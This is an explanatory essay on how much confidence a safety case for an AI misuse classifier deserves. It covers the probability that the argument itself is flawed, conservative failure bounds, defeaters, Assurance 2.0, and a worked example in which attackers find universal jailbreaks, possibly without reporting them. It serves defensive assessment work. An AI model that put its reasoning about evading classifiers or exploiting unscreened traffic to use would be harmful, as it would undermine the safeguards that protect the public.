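Anthropic raised its risk rating in August 2026 because it had left its contractors' traffic out of its argument, not because its classifiers had got worse. The risk estimate in a safety case depends on the reasoning being sound, so anyone who relies on it also needs to know how likely the reasoning is to be wrong and how much harm an error could cause.

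### When a flaw in the argument is the main risk

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

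In the example, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Together these give a risk of about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly.

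They recommend checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, part of the theory is that a novice needs many answers over a long period. The model is the set of uplift equations, and the calculations include the pseudo-code that appears to count some of the risk twice. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic would miss a mistake about what novices need.

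For a classifier, the second term can easily exceed a strict safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in ten million, and the chance would be one in 1,000 if the classifier gave no protection. If there is a 1% chance that the argument for the classifier is wrong and it gives no protection, that alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times the threshold. To meet the threshold, the developer would have to get the chance of such an error below one in 10,000. Anthropic's omission can't establish an error rate, because few companies have published comparable arguments, but it makes a rate as low as one in 10,000 hard to believe.

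Ord and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can, in general, mean the true risk is lower than estimated. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the problem has no solution. One reply is that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, though it can't remove it. For example, a developer might also argue that novices would fail in the laboratory even if they got every answer they wanted. But if both arguments rely on the same experts' opinion of what novices can do, they may fail together, as layers of safeguards can.

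### How doubt adds to the miss rate

Suppose a developer is 99% confident that a classifier misses no more than 0.1% of harmful requests. The risk calculation uses a single miss rate, and 0.1% is too low because it ignores the 1% chance that the true rate is higher.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, work out the highest average failure rate that fits such a belief. Let the developer have confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*. In the worst case, the probability is exactly *y* if the developer is right, and the system always fails if the developer is wrong. The average is

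(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.001, this is 0.01099, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the miss rate in the developer's claim, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Improving the claim to 0.01% at the same confidence would lower the average only to 1.01%. To use 0.1% as a safe figure in the rest of the case, the developer would need 99.91% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.01%.

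A system that always fails may seem too pessimistic an assumption, but it describes Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers weren't running. Fortunately, a few successes are enough to make this extreme case unlikely. Bishop and colleagues calculate how the bound changes for someone who starts with 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.05%:

| Demands since then, all without failure | Highest average failure rate that fits the belief |
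|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% |

These figures assume that the requests are representative of real use and that somebody would notice every failure. Fifty blocked requests in a public app are no evidence about a platform with different settings. Sending a few dozen plainly harmful requests through every route is therefore an easy way to rule out the worst case. It doesn't show that the miss rate against a skilled attacker is 0.05%, because plainly harmful requests aren't representative of what that attacker would send.

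The bound in the table can't fall below 0.05%, however many successes follow, unless the expert starts with some belief that the system has no faults. With a 50% prior belief in perfection, the bound after 1,000 successes is 0.019%. Aircraft engineers rely on similar reasoning to certify software that they could never test for long enough. A classifier's developer can't use this reasoning, because every classifier discussed here has known misses.

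When British engineers assessed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s, the software in its main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The engineers then reviewed the safety of the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Later tests supported this weaker claim with high confidence. A classifier's developer could similarly reduce what the classifier has to achieve, for example by removing dangerous knowledge from the model or limiting who can use it.

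### Defeaters and the search for doubts

A confidence figure doesn't help a reviewer find a mistake in the argument. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposes building confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and eliminating them one at a time, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon. On this view, a successful test means little until someone explains which doubt it removes.

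They distinguish three kinds of defeater, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | A classifier that a red team failed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | Someone has a working universal jailbreak |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is really a bat | The red team tested an older version |
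| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is too young to fly | The red team lacked the skill to succeed |

Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a medical device whose users might enter the wrong numbers. The argument lists three faults in the keypad design and shows that the designers dealt with each. Goodenough and colleagues attach an undercutting defeater to this step, the possibility that the designers missed a relevant fault. A thorough review of a small keypad might eventually make that doubt unreasonable, but for a classifier it is certainly justified. The developer therefore has to limit the consequences of missed faults instead of eliminating the doubt.

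Some researchers express confidence in a claim as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. For example, they give the claim that a keypad's markings are clear a score of "four out of six". This score isn't a probability, and they pay more attention to the two remaining doubts than to the score itself. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each eliminated doubt should add.

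The score is also easy to inflate. A developer with one serious unanswered doubt could add twenty trivial ones, answer them all and report 20 out of 21. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording each defeater's severity, the reasons for including it and any reasons for dismissing it. These records are useful for classifiers because assumptions change. A team might reasonably dismiss the doubt that novices could automate their search for jailbreaks, then need to reconsider when a better model comes out.

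### What Assurance 2.0 requires

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, combines the search for defeaters with stricter rules for the argument itself. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they aim for "indefeasible" confidence. Doubts may remain, but the developer must have examined every credible one and be confident that none would change the decision.

In Assurance 2.0, the sub-claims at each step must logically guarantee the claim above them. If a developer divides the risk by hazard, a side-claim has to state that the list of hazards is complete. For traditional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that experts diligently applied an established method of hazard analysis. For a classifier, no method could justify that side-claim. The developer can make the step valid again by dividing the risk into listed and unlisted failures, which cover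 everything by definition, but then has to support a separate claim about the unlisted ones.

The method also separates what somebody measured from the useful conclusion they draw from it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes that returned from combat had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed it, because planes hit there had mostly not returned. A developer who studies only the attacks that a classifier flagged could make the same mistake, because the most dangerous attacks are missing from the data.

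Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by the size of the risk each poses. If a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern, the developer must fix the problem or change the argument. Doubts that pose smaller risks may remain if their combined risk is acceptable, so ten might be tolerable when a hundred aren't. For each of these doubts, the developer considers how likely it is that someone wrongly judged it unimportant, and the worst that could happen if so.

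Confidence in a safety case is hard to assess when some failures are ones nobody has imagined. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how the reasoning can become circular. Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring for novel attacks, but monitoring may miss one, and assessing the remaining doubt requires knowing how harmful that novel attack would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm whatever its cause. If experts can estimate how much harm attackers would do using the model without a classifier, that estimate is an upper limit on the harm from any unlisted way past the classifier.

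Assurance 2.0 also assumes a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby mainly address traditional software. Nobody understands a classifier's learned settings that well. A developer can still use the method to find missing steps in the argument, but today's classifiers probably couldn't fully meet its standard.

### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of the template by Goemans and colleagues. They examined a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components all holding. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could be that confident, and the seven components were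 only a fragment of a full safety case.

The researchers calculated confidence in the whole argument in two ways. The first method multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes the components are independent. The second adds up the doubts about each component, which gives a lower limit on confidence even if the components are related. The results are similar when confidence in the components is high but can differ a lot when it isn't. With the researchers' illustrative starting values, which included 60%, 90% and 80% for the main evidence, the first method gave 20% and the second gave zero.

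Both methods penalise thoroughness. If a developer adds a claim about unlisted failures and is 90% confident in it, the calculated confidence in the whole case falls. Deleting the claim raises the number again but makes the argument worse. Bloomfield and Rushby recognised this problem and replied that a reviewer should reject the shortened argument because its conclusion no longer follows from the remaining claims.

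They have since stopped recommending either method for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a method that considers why a claim has several sub-claims. Two different kinds of evidence that address the same concern can increase confidence, but doubts can still add up when every sub-claim is necessary. Most of the argument for a classifier rests on necessary sub-claims, since good repair times don't help on traffic that the classifier never sees. With four necessary claims, each held with 95% confidence, confidence in all four is between 80% (if the doubts never overlap) and 95% (if they overlap completely).

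There is good reason to distrust such calculations. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested 12 published methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway changed the original authors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. More sophisticated mathematics evidently didn't prevent this, since five of the methods used Bayesian networks, which represent how beliefs depend on each other, and five used theories of evidence that treat ignorance separately from disbelief.

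Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their newer method avoids these counterexamples because reviewers check the logic before anyone calculates a number. That is encouraging, but someone may still devise a counterexample to the new method, just as a classifier that blocks every published jailbreak may still miss a new one.

The starting probabilities are another weak point. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. The panel put the chance that cyber risks would develop faster than monitoring at 71%, and the chance that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down at 67%. Estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points across ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but all ten runs could share the same error. The panel did outperform a public forecasting site on a selected set of questions, which the researchers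 regard as preliminary evidence.

Describing confidence without numbers can cause misunderstandings. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, where decision-makers interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. Relying on numbers can also be dangerous. Their example is the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about its seals in cold weather. For a classifier, a rough range is probably the best compromise. Nobody can distinguish 92% confidence from 94%, but it is useful to know whether a safety case would still pass if there were a 10% chance that it was wrong.

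### A skeleton for a classifier's safety case

The invented example below combines these ideas. As in the earlier worked example, novices make ten attempts a year and the unprotected model adds 0.141 expected successful attacks a year. The developer's threshold is 0.05.

| Claim | What the developer states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top | For six months after release, the model adds successful attacks at a rate of at most 0.05 a year. This covers all traffic, and novices with up to $30,000 who together spend at most 200 hours a month looking for jailbreaks | Claims 1, 2 and 3 |
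| 1 | The classifier screens all traffic on every route | Billing records compared with the classifier's records; test requests on each route |
| 2 | Listed failures add at most 0.025 | Retests of each failure, converted into risk |
| 3 | Unlisted failures add at most 0.020 | Claims 3a to 3d |
| 3a: search effort | Testers at least as able as the attackers spent 3,000 hours on this version | Records of hours and skill |
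| 3b: rate of new finds | They found no universal jailbreak, and smaller finds weren't becoming more frequent | Test logs, with a Good–Turing estimate for the smaller finds |
| 3c: detection | The developer will learn of a new universal jailbreak within 14 days | Trials with decoy jailbreaks |
| 3d: response | The developer will block it within another 6 days | Timed repairs |

The figure in claim 3 is calculated from the claims below it. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak imply a discovery rate of at most about one per 1,000 hours. Attackers spend 2,400 hours a year, so they should find at most 2.4 universal jailbreaks a year. If each works for 20 days, attackers have a working jailbreak on up to 48 days a year, or 13% of the time. Assuming that the added risk is proportional to that time, unlisted failures add 0.13 × 0.141, or about 0.018. The calculation covers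 only universal jailbreaks, so the developer also has to defend the assumption that novices gain little from jailbreaks that aren't universal.

A reviewer might raise three defeaters.

The testers may have attacked a different version from the one deployed. The developer can resolve this doubt completely by comparing the tested model, classifier and threshold with the deployed ones, then repeating some of the attacks on the live service.

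**An attacker may find a jailbreak and tell nobody.** This breaks the argument as it stands, because the 14-day limit covers only jailbreaks that the developer hears about. If 2.4 of the ten attackers each find one and use it throughout their project, they add 0.24 × 0.141, or about 0.034. Listed failures add 0.025, bringing the total to 0.059, above the threshold. The developer can repair the argument with more testing. If the red team reaches 9,000 hours and finds nothing, at most 0.8 attackers a year should succeed, and unlisted failures add only 0.011 even if nobody ever detects them.

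**The attackers may be better at finding failures than the testers.** More hours from the same testers won't resolve this doubt, but the developer can hire the best team available and use that team's discovery rate. The remaining doubt may then be small for novices with $30,000, since they probably couldn't afford a better team. It remains serious for a group with a state's resources, and the developer should state that the safety case doesn't cover such groups.

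After the extra testing, the estimated total is 0.036 (0.025 + 0.011). The developer should also allow for the chance that the whole argument is wrong. If the argument is wrong and the classifier gives no protection, the added risk is 0.141. With a 10% chance of this, the average is 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 0.141, or about 0.047, which still passes. The case fails once the chance of error exceeds about 13%. If the estimated total had been 0.045, a 6% chance of error would have made the case fail. A developer who is unsure of the argument therefore needs an estimate well below the threshold.

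If the doubts add up, a total of 13% leaves only about 2% for each of the six claims in the table that rest directly on evidence. The figure of 0.141 might also be too low if tests underestimated what the model can do.

### Who should look for the mistakes?

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias. The standard example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

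AI companies have the same problem, along with a commercial reason to release their models. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the goal is to show that the system is safe, not to find out whether it is. Feakins and colleagues, who specialize in traditional safety engineering, also warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made. They note that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that developing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

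They also disagree with AI researchers who treat arguments about an organisation's culture as relevant only to less capable systems. Anthropic's coverage gap supports their view, because for eleven months nobody questioned the setting that caused it. Evidence about who may change such settings, and who checks them, would have been more useful than another thousand hours of red teaming.

The main remedy is to have other people look for mistakes. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the people writing a safety case begin by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't help to write it then look for defeaters, and outsiders do the same after them. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. A member of the review team credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they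 had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

An AI company knows far more about its classifier than an outside reviewer does, and often decides what the reviewer can see. For AI companies, it is therefore too optimistic to compare the process to a trial, as Barrett and colleagues do, in which the opposing biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. A reviewer who received only Anthropic's red-team results couldn't have discovered the contractors' traffic. Outside reviewers need access to settings, traffic records and staff, and they should preferably work for someone other than the company they are reviewing.

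Reviewers may also need to be required to argue against the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends "counterclaims and countercases" to protect against confirmation bias. For a classifier, one reviewer could be assigned to argue that some traffic goes unscreened, and another that a novice could obtain a working jailbreak within a week. The first reviewer would then have a reason to ask for every setting that can switch the classifier off. The outside auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire could do this work if their standards require it.

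Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a related idea, the "risk case", which sets out why a system is dangerous. Some AI researchers want to review one alongside each safety case, but Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A separate document could become as much of a formality as the safety case itself. Attaching each counter-argument to the relevant claim seems better, because the developer then has to answer it, change the claim or record why the doubt is acceptable.
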